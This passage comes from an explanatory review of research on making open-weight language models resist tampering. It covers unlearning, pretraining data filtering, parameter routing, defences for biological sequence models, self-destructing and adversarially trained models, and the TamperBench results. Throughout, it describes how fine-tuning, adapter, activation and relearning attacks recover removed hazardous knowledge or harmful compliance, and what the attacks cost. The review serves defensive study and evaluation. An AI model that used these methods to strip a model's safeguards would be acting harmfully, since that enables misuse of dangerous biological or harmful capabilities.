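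The tests covered RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, using historical dates, general knowledge from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After the attack, the unlearned model's accuracy was always at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same training. That ratio counts correct guesses, so if the original scored 65%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about 80% of the original's knowledge above chance. Sampling error was at most about 5.5 points, too small to change the conclusion. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU reduced the model's score on material it was meant to keep to 25%, the attack still recovered much of the forgotten material.

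Deeb and Roger also built a case where they knew the knowledge was hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays while holding half of its layers fixed, then trained only the previously fixed half to suppress some of the birthdays and keep the rest. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hiding even when a model suppresses particular facts rather than a whole subject.

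### Many methods under the same attacks

Łucki and colleagues tested two unlearning methods, and Deeb and Roger tested three. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods and 64 models, and released the models for others to study. The methods included RMU with and without latent adversarial training, circuit breaking, RepNoise and TAR. Fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, which is very little time to teach a model a subject. Defences designed to withstand tampering were also easy to undo.

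Che and colleagues also found that a model's resistance to tampering helps predict its resistance to prompts the testers have not tried. The results therefore matter for closed models too, even though their users cannot change the weights.

Later work has not reversed the finding for RMU. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack on Llama-3.1-8B raised the RMU model's accuracy by 27 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and a newer variant's by 30. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports an even fuller recovery of forgotten material after gradient ascent on a smaller model, Yi-6B. Unlearning lowered the model's score on that material from 78.9% to zero, and relearning raised it to 78.2%. A measure of how far its representations had drifted from the original model's also fell, from 31.7 to 1.0, so relearning had apparently returned the model almost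 to its earlier state.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, describes an attempt to restore knowledge by removing one direction from the representations. Accuracy rose substantially for RMU, and NPO regained 64% of what it had lost, while removing random directions had no significant effect. Two other methods showed no confirmed recovery, so they may have erased the knowledge or hidden it in a way that this attack cannot reach.

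### How a test can tell relearning from uncovering

The most direct check is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the material:

knowledge uncovered = score of the unlearned model after the attack − score of the untaught model after the same attack

Deeb and Roger ran this check on their invented birthdays. A model that had never been exposed to them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the attacker's training, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays recovered to 83%, so more than 50 points came from information still in the weights.

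For real biology, an untaught model is one pretrained without the dangerous documents, and the 2024 re-tests had no such model. Invented facts avoid this problem, but they may be easier to remove because the model learns them late, as the wrapper account would suggest. When a model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods left less than 35% to recover, compared with at least 88% for facts from pretraining. Tests that use invented facts can therefore make a method look more durable than it would be against knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind that matters for weapons.

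A low score after an attack is also weaker evidence than a high one, because unlearning may have broken the model or the attack may have been too weak. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* compared 11 treated models and found that some regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some models looked robust when the attacker had only retain-set data, but an attacker who also had forget-set data recovered most of the forgotten content from them. Deeb and Roger point to a third possibility: each fact could be hidden in a different place in the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Their test can prove that a model still has hidden knowledge, but a low score does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

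They also acknowledge that safety doesn't require erasing knowledge, only making it hard enough to reach. RMU did not meet even this lower standard, because ten harmless examples were enough to recover the knowledge.

### Layered unlearning and distillation

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes a defence against attackers who have only part of the forgotten data. The developer divides that data into parts and makes the model unlearn them in stages. With two parts, A and B, the first stage suppresses A while training the model to keep B, and the second suppresses both. The model should then have one mechanism that hides A alone and another that hides A and B together. An attacker who trains on B removes the shared mechanism and leaves A hidden.

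This made several unlearning methods more resistant to relearning. The order matters, though, because an attacker who has A can undo both mechanisms and recover B. The method also exploits the weakness that Deeb and Roger identified in their own test. It hides the knowledge in separate places, so a better score doesn't show that the model has lost any of it.

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), goes further towards erasure. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first took a model that had an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate one that had never acquired that ability. Even with this ideal teacher, a little fine-tuning brought the ability back. They then trained a student with random weights to imitate an unlearned teacher. This student learned the wanted abilities and was much harder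 to retrain in the unwanted one, because it had started with no hidden knowledge and the teacher's outputs had not supplied any.

Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so the team also tried a compromise. They mixed random noise into the weights of an unlearned model and used distillation to repair the damage:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · noise

A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also more of the model's other knowledge, so the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as robust as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but needed only 60–80% of the computation and labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data. Those figures come from experiments with languages and arithmetic. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

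On that evidence, developers can remove knowledge from a finished model, but doing so takes most of the compute used to train it. Circuit breaking, by comparison, took 20 minutes. A company that already distils its large models into smaller ones for release would need much less extra compute, since it would only have to unlearn the dangerous subjects in the teacher first.

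## 2025: leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Developers can avoid having to remove dangerous knowledge from a model later by taking the documents that contain it out of the pretraining data. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published a large test of this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author, had the original idea for the project. A year before the paper was published, she had told Knight that the training data was the right place to intervene.

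On EleutherAI's blog, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that a model with no dangerous knowledge would be of little use to an attacker even if it never refused a request. The attacker would have to find text containing the missing knowledge and train the model on it.

### The filter and the models

The filter has two stages, because checking every document closely would take too much computation. First, a simple program searches each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. Many documents use the terms without teaching anything harmful, so a classifier then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain dangerous knowledge. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the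 computation needed to train the model.

The team trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens were for annealing, a final phase with more specialised and instructional text. One model received unfiltered data. For the strongly filtered model, the team removed every document that the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weakly filtered model had the same pretraining data as the strongly filtered one, but the team used the classifier to check the flagged annealing documents and removed only 4.96% of all annealing documents. The team repeated some of the remaining text for both filtered models so that all three trained on the same number of tokens.

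The models differ only in their training data, so a model trained without the knowledge can serve as the comparison that the 2024 tests of unlearning lacked. The team released the models so that other researchers could use them in the same way.

### Results before and after attack

The team found that a model could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so they used 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone. They also prepared 1,076 questions for which testers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so that it cannot compare the answers for clues.

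For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute, was hard to run reliably, and had damaged the model in earlier tests. They then fine-tuned every model on the WMDP forget set for about 10,000 steps. Two runs updated all the weights, and two more trained adapters, the method that had defeated TAR.

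| Test | Filtered models | Circuit-breaking models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with options shown, no attack | Below the unfiltered model | Lowest scores |
| Questions without options, no attack | At the guessing level | Slightly higher |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | No change | Protection soon lost |
| Fine-tuning on biothreat text | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Less than a tenth of that resistance |
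| Answer supplied in the prompt | Answer well | Mostly fail to use it |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer in the prompt | Defence fails | Defence fails |

Unlike the TAR models, the filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge outside biology, common sense and reading.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on harmless text from Wikipedia, the models' biology scores did not change. This is the clearest sign that filtering works differently from TAR and RMU, which had both failed the same test. An ordinary user could therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally undoing the safeguard.

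The attack on biothreat text used 305 million tokens, which is a small amount compared with pretraining:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

That is about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Even so, it was the longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues could find in research on safeguards for models of this kind. The test ended at 10,000 steps, and the team reported that the models were still resistant. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same figure as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, at a computing cost of under $100. The attack is affordable on either interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues' main figures show the mean of the four runs, so they do not show how far the most successful one got.

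O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They expect data to be the greater obstacle. They had a ready-made collection of relevant papers for their attack, whereas somebody trying to teach a model how to make a weapon would have to find or write more dangerous material and need the expertise to judge it. This protection is plausible, but nobody has measured how much an attack weakens when its data is worse.

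### What a filtered model can still do

A model can use a fact it never memorised if the fact is in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts, but about as well as the unfiltered model when given them. An AI agent that can search the internet could find such passages itself. The team points out that its user could search for them too, so the agent would add less than it seems to, at least when the information is easy to find.

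Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text wherever the text comes from. Adding it to a filtered model combined the strengths of both methods against most attacks. But fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking and lets the model use the supplied passage again, so none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

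Attacks that altered the filtered models' activations as they ran, without changing their weights, raised scores surprisingly far on multiple-choice questions but did not work on questions without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks made the models better at spotting the right answer from its wording, without giving them any new knowledge of biology. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and worse on those without options.

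As well as leaving knowledge out, the team tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors and added the results to the annealing data. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real material under attack, but it often raised their biology scores before the attack. The false documents may have taught them enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

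Filtering has worked less well against unwanted behaviour, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The likely reason is that expert facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents keeps the facts out of the model, whereas a model can learn to be rude from almost any collection of human writing, and a few examples are enough to bring the rudeness out. Casper and colleagues add that it is still unclear how to filter subjects where harmful and useful knowledge overlap closely, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

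### Whether the lead has held

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, described a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tasks. The drop was a third of the model's margin over random guessing, which was small to begin with. A classifier's accuracy on test documents did not reliably predict how well it filtered. The most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on artificial documents, but when the researchers used it as a second check on the training data, the filtered model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered one. They left fine-tuning attacks to later work.

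Companies have published little about how they filter their training data. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), mentions filtering out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in that model. They say it is hard to tell why, because developers often don't report how much they removed.

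Two other teams have compared how well filtering and unlearning resist fine-tuning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on Wikipedia without its biology articles. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from a collection of educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Both teams used RMU for unlearning and measured how much text an attacker needed to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

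| Test | Largest model | What the attacker had to recover | Advantage of document filtering over unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Answers to expert biology questions | More than 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Ability to predict biology text | About 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Ability to predict medical text | 1.5 times |

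Filtering performed better each time, but its lead ranged from large to slight. The choice of measure may explain much of this variation. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and common vocabulary, which takes little training, whereas answering expert questions requires particular facts.

By the easier measure, the absolute amount of text an attacker needs can be tiny. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed a fifth of the training text to keep medicine out of models with up to a billion parameters. An attacker needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to make the largest filtered model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, so the attack added about 0.0005% to its training text. When the team also applied RMU to the filtered models, the attack needed up to about 1.5 times as much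 text.

The effect of model size also depends on what researchers measure. Before any attack, filtering hinders larger models more. Rathi and Radford measure this as a slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30 in their largest models, so an unfiltered model could have learned as much medicine with about a thirtieth of the compute.

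The effect of model size is less clear after an attack. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning data, relative to their pretraining, to regain the filtered knowledge, although RMU weakened faster with size than filtering did. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the amount of text needed to undo filtering stayed close to 100,000 tokens as the models grew ninefold. The models in these studies were all small. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model was nearly 60 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn more from each document that a filter misses.

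### Filtering words and training against the rest

Document filters keep or remove whole documents, but an otherwise harmless page can contain a few sentences on a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. They replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict, so the model could still learn from the rest of the page.

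This raised the slowdown on medicine from about 30 to more than 7,000, and did less damage to biology for the same effect on medicine. Retraining the models to recover medicine also took 13 times as much text as it did with RMU. *Bergson* (2026) provides separate evidence that knowledge is concentrated in certain tokens. It fine-tuned the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on biology text and estimated how much each token contributed to what the model learned. Leaving out the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on biology questions about 20 times as much as leaving out a random 10%.

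A model that has never read about a subject might be unable to recognise questions about it, and so fail to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Refusals matter because they are one of the few remaining defences when a user puts the missing information in the prompt.

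Glarou and Jaggi put some of the removed documents to use. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form,

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇ℓ_removed(θ)

where ℓ_removed is the loss on the removed documents, η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training then continues and can repair unintended damage. In the largest model, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to restore medicine, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew with size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

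The attacker's loss fell gradually, whereas it had collapsed within a few steps when Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise cross-entropy. It stayed above the filtered model's loss for the whole attack. However, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data, and performance in biology fell somewhat more than it did under filtering alone.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

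Shilov and colleagues note that when the filter in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Loosening any such filter keeps more useful text but also lets more dangerous text through. They propose keeping all the data and controlling where in the model the dangerous knowledge is stored.

The idea comes from gradient routing, a 2024 method that sets aside some of the model's parameters for an unwanted subject and deletes them after training. In Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, the treatment of each document depends on its label:

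| Label | Parameters in use | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | All | Removable ones only |
| Harmless | Permanent ones only | Permanent ones only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Training on harmless text with the removable parameters switched off prepares the model to work without them. The treatment of uncertain documents makes the method tolerant of the classifier's mistakes. Once the removable parameters specialise in the dangerous subject, the model relies mainly on them to process any text about it, so they also store most of what the model learns from documents that the classifier missed.

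Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, their method removed more Spanish than filtering did, but it also made the model's English somewhat worse. In the Wikipedia experiment, an attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the model's knowledge of biology, as many as with the stricter of two filters and seven times as many as with RMU. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by about 6%.

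In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built an 800-million-parameter model with separate, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A company could keep the full model for trusted users and delete the sensitive modules from the version it released. To produce five versions by filtering the training data instead, it would have to train five models.

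In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering when the labels were accurate. When half the training data had no labels, deleting a module left much less of the knowledge in the model. Roland and colleagues measured what was left by the share of ordinary training that would produce the same loss, which was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. They also fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens for each deleted subject, and the modular models resisted relearning about as well as the filtered ones. *Deep Ignorance* used a much larger attack of 305 million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack than theirs to recover part of the knowledge.

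Two papers from October 2026 apply similar methods to models that have already been pretrained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes a way to move dangerous knowledge into removable sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Further training on dangerous text changes only the removable sub-networks, while the knowledge in the others is supposed to decay. As with unlearning, some of that knowledge may remain because the model has already learned it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* extends the idea to behaviour, where filtering has been weakest, in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

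### Biological sequence models

Data filtering is also the usual safeguard for open-weight models trained on DNA or proteins. Evo 2, for example, was trained on the genomes of many organisms to predict DNA sequences. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, to keep the model from helping anyone design a dangerous virus.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the missing viruses and tested it on others. The team included Mazeika and Henderson, who had worked on TAR and on self-destructing models. When the test virus belonged to the same genus as those in the fine-tuning data, 50 steps were enough for the model to predict its sequence as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Fine-tuning helped much less when the test virus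 came from a different genus. In one case, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps had no significant effect.

They also tested whether Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, close to that of a protein model trained without filtering. Even before fine-tuning, a simple classifier could extract comparable predictions from Evo 2's internal representations. Filtering had made the information harder to get from the model's output, but the model had evidently learned some of it from the remaining data.

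*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reported weaker results with the same model. The researchers fine-tuned it on 110 viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. Median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. The version fine-tuned on human viruses could also predict, slightly better than chance, which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

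Neither team had an unfiltered Evo 2, so they could not tell how much ability the filter had removed in the first place. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training their own protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on others, and the gap widened with size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then closed it almost completely. For the largest model this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations), or less than $80 of computing. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, pretraining had taken

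6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5,700 exaFLOPs

so the attack needed less than half a percent of the original compute. Recovery cost more for larger models, but Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, which makes the trend less certain.

These attacks were easy partly because the missing sequences are in public databases, so an attacker did not have to collect expert material. O'Brien and colleagues are counting on the difficulty of collecting such material to protect language models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering in biological models as a way to slow or deter adversaries rather than block them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous data in addition to filtering. Their models learned little about one family of viruses from the others, and Wei and colleagues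 found much the same across genera. An attacker who could not get the relevant sequences would therefore have trouble substituting similar ones.

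## New defences and common tests, 2025 to 2026

Filtering the training data cannot help a developer whose model is already trained, so other groups kept looking for ways to protect finished models. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such defences, most published since 2025. The majority try to stop harmful behaviour from returning, as TAR and RepNoise do. A few let it return but make the model lose its general ability in the process, so it stops refusing harmful requests but can no longer carry them out.

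### Making harmful training ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a method that is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage everything the model can do. Henderson and colleagues' earlier self-destructing model was intended to become useless only for one harmful task.

The method depends on how two gradients line up. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's fine-tuning step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η·g_a, which changes the loss on ordinary tasks by roughly

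change in ordinary loss ≈ −η (g_a · g_b)

If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and a step that teaches the model harmful answers also makes it slightly better at ordinary tasks. If they point in opposite directions, the same step makes the model worse at them. SEAM trains the model towards this state by minimising

L = ℓ_unlearn + α · ℓ_refuse + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

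The cosine is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions. The unlearning term makes harmful answers less likely, so the attacker needs more steps to restore them and damages the model more in the process. The refusal term, which is the prediction loss on refusals, keeps the model stable. Without it, even before any attack, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing. Attacks no longer harmed general ability when the cosine term was removed.

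Minimising the cosine exactly would require a matrix describing how each gradient changes with the weights, which is as impractical to compute as the one TAR leaves out. Wang and colleagues instead estimate these changes by calculating each gradient at the current weights and at very slightly different weights, then taking the difference.

SEAM was applied to Llama-2-7b using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples. The model's average score on four general tests fell only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and it learned new harmless tasks about as well as before. It was then fine-tuned on other harmful examples at five learning rates. The stronger attacks made models with most of the competing defences much more harmful and left their general ability intact. The SEAM model was the least harmful throughout, and under the strongest attack its general score dropped below 30%, close to guessing on some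 tests.

Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its general score is above 30%. They report that no attack in their main comparison achieved this. In a separate test, the defence had seen seven categories of harm and the attacker used seven others. There, the weakest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7%, just over the threshold, and left the general score at 49.7%. The undefended model reached 27.1% harmfulness under the same attack. They tried a few attacks adapted to the defence, but left two things for later work, tests on very large models and a fuller study of attackers who deliberately preserve the model's abilities. The second gap is serious, because SEAM deters only attackers who cannot avoid damaging those abilities.

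### Training against a learned attacker

To avoid the cost of TAR's simulated attacks, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, replaced the fine-tuning with a second, smaller neural network that produces an attack in a single calculation. This network takes in the model's internal activations while the model processes a harmful request, and outputs an adapter intended to make the model comply. The attacker and defender then take turns to improve:

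minimise over θ_D, maximise over φ: E[ −log σ(s_safe − s_harmful) ]

Here θ_D denotes the weights that the defender adjusts, and φ denotes the attacking network's weights. The s values are the log-probabilities that the model gives to a safe and a harmful answer with the attacker's adapter in place, and σ converts their difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the attacked model still gives the safe answer a higher probability than the harmful one. The defender also trains on ordinary tasks, with the adapter removed so that the attack does not interfere.

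Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters against 52 attacks. They report that it was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences and reduced general performance by less than 0.5%. Many of the attacks only change the prompt, so the overall figure does not show how well AntiDote resists fine-tuning.

The learned attacker produces only adapters, whereas a real attacker can update every weight. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists AntiDote among the defences built mainly for adapter attacks, and argues that resisting full fine-tuning requires much longer simulated attacks. Its own method, PATCHER, makes these affordable by reusing them. The computer runs one long attack, records the total change δ that it made to the weights, and then trains the defence for many steps against that same δ:

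L = α · ℓ_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · ℓ_safe(θ)

The loss on safe answers, ℓ_safe, has to be low both for the released model and for that model with the attack added. The paper gives a mathematical argument for simulating longer attacks. The error in the defender's estimate of which way to move has an upper limit, which rises with the gap between the number of steps simulated and the number the real attacker takes.

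According to the abstract, PATCHER reduced the success rate of attacks by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three sets of harmful requests, compared with the next best method. Those figures come from the most favourable of three fine-tuning datasets. With the least favourable, the success rate on the first set of requests fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine combinations of dataset and requests. In one, 91.2% of harmful requests succeeded against TAR, compared with 56.0% against the ordinary model. The main tests used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

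### Spectral deformation and the limit on slowing training

All these methods except the self-destructive ones try to make harmful fine-tuning take longer. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, asked how much protection the delay can give. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise.

The speed of training depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a long step overshoots, so the learning rate has to be low. Take a toy model with two weights, a and b, that answers a·b·x when the correct answer is y. The curvature of its squared error with respect to b is

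∂²(a·b·x − y)² / ∂b² = 2a²x²

Multiplying a by 1,000 and dividing b by 1,000 leaves every answer unchanged. But it makes this curvature a million times larger, so training b requires a learning rate a million times lower.

Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, is meant to make a language model hard to fine-tune. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a large number and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. An attacker who then fine-tunes at a normal learning rate breaks the model. At a learning rate low enough to avoid this, the updates are so small that they are lost to rounding. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds.

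Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already unlearned dangerous biology. With a large enough multiplier, the model broke down within a few training steps at all five learning rates they tried, and its biology score stayed near 20%. The defence changed the model's general test scores before the attack by at most about one point. Three training algorithms designed to cope with curvature also failed to get around the defence at high multipliers.

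But they do not claim that SpecDef is secure. It protects against people who fine-tune the model in the usual way, and someone who knows about it can reverse it. They also proved a more general limit. If M is the largest singular value in the defended model, an attacker with enough knowledge can bring it down to

M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times larger. For example, if M is 100 million, a fourfold increase in size reduces it to 100. If the defender responds by squaring M, the attacker only has to double k. The attacker's cost therefore rises with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier, and the team's experiments agreed with this prediction.

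Rosati and colleagues identify three ways a defender could slow training. The first is to surround the model with bad solutions in which training gets stuck, but these are rare, hard to find and possible to escape. The second is to move the weights further from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model always starts fairly close to one, and earlier attempts had failed. The third is to raise curvature. Under standard assumptions about neural networks, a defender can do this without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and the theorem shows that a knowledgeable attacker can undo such changes with modest effort. Slower training can still protect against accidents and unskilled attackers. The theorem concerns the number of training steps, not the data an attacker needs, so it does not rule out protection that comes from keeping knowledge out of the model in the first place.

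The same paper also tested about ten earlier defences by fine-tuning them on biology until they scored 60% on WMDP:

| Defence | Score before attack | Score after attack at the lowest learning rate | Steps to reach 60% at the other four learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60.7% | 10–30 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 23–40 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 59.5% | 23–33 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 30–40 |
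| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66–126 |

TAR was clearly the best of these methods. At the lowest learning rate, it barely weakened over about 500 fine-tuning steps, but at a higher rate, which an attacker can choose, it lasted about 100 steps.

The strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* also failed to resist the attack. At the highest learning rate, it reached 61.8% after about 126 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 for which O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance. The two results are hard to compare because the model scored 40.8% before the attack, so the test probably included many questions of a kind that O'Brien and colleagues had taken care to exclude, those a model can partly guess from the answer options. The result is still a reason to test filtering independently.

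### Every model in TamperBench

Many teams chose their own attacks, so it was hard to tell which defence was best. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues first released in February 2026, compares models by their worst score under the same attacks, with the loss of general ability capped at 10%. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defences' developers.

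All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. An attacker gains little from using an unusual method, since the most effective kind of attack averaged 0.84 over all the models, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples and 0.81 for adapters.

The defences made little difference. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.88, and the version with CRL, a successor to circuit breaking, reached 0.87. Both averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks. CRL helped more against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, after which it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. TAR had the lowest worst score of the five defended models, at about 0.76. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU,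 compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The other three defended models used circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse even when someone interferes with its internal signal for refusal. Hossain and colleagues found that these three defences generally failed to reduce harmfulness after tampering.

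The cap on lost ability matters because, without it, the attack that made Qwen3-8B most harmful also lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four of them, including CRL and the self-destructive method SDD, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but harmfulness under malicious attack still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

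One objection to such tests is that outsiders may set up a defence badly. To allow for this, the team took two of the defences, one of them a version of TAR, and searched for the settings that best resisted a weakened attack that used few steps and little harmful data. The search helped a good deal against that attack. Booster, for example, lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Every version still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82 after the full attack. These defences may therefore be useful against accidental or half-hearted tampering.

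Larger models were no harder to tamper with in preliminary tests of 30 trials each. Adapters trained on harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. Neither large model had an added defence.

In one version of the abstract, Hossain and colleagues describe Triplet as a leading defence. They drop this claim in the extended paper and conclude that current defences largely fail. In both versions, they measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it has the knowledge to fulfil them. The results therefore do not apply to models with filtered training data. It also means they test TAR on refusals, where it had always been weakest.

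### Following the attack from start to finish

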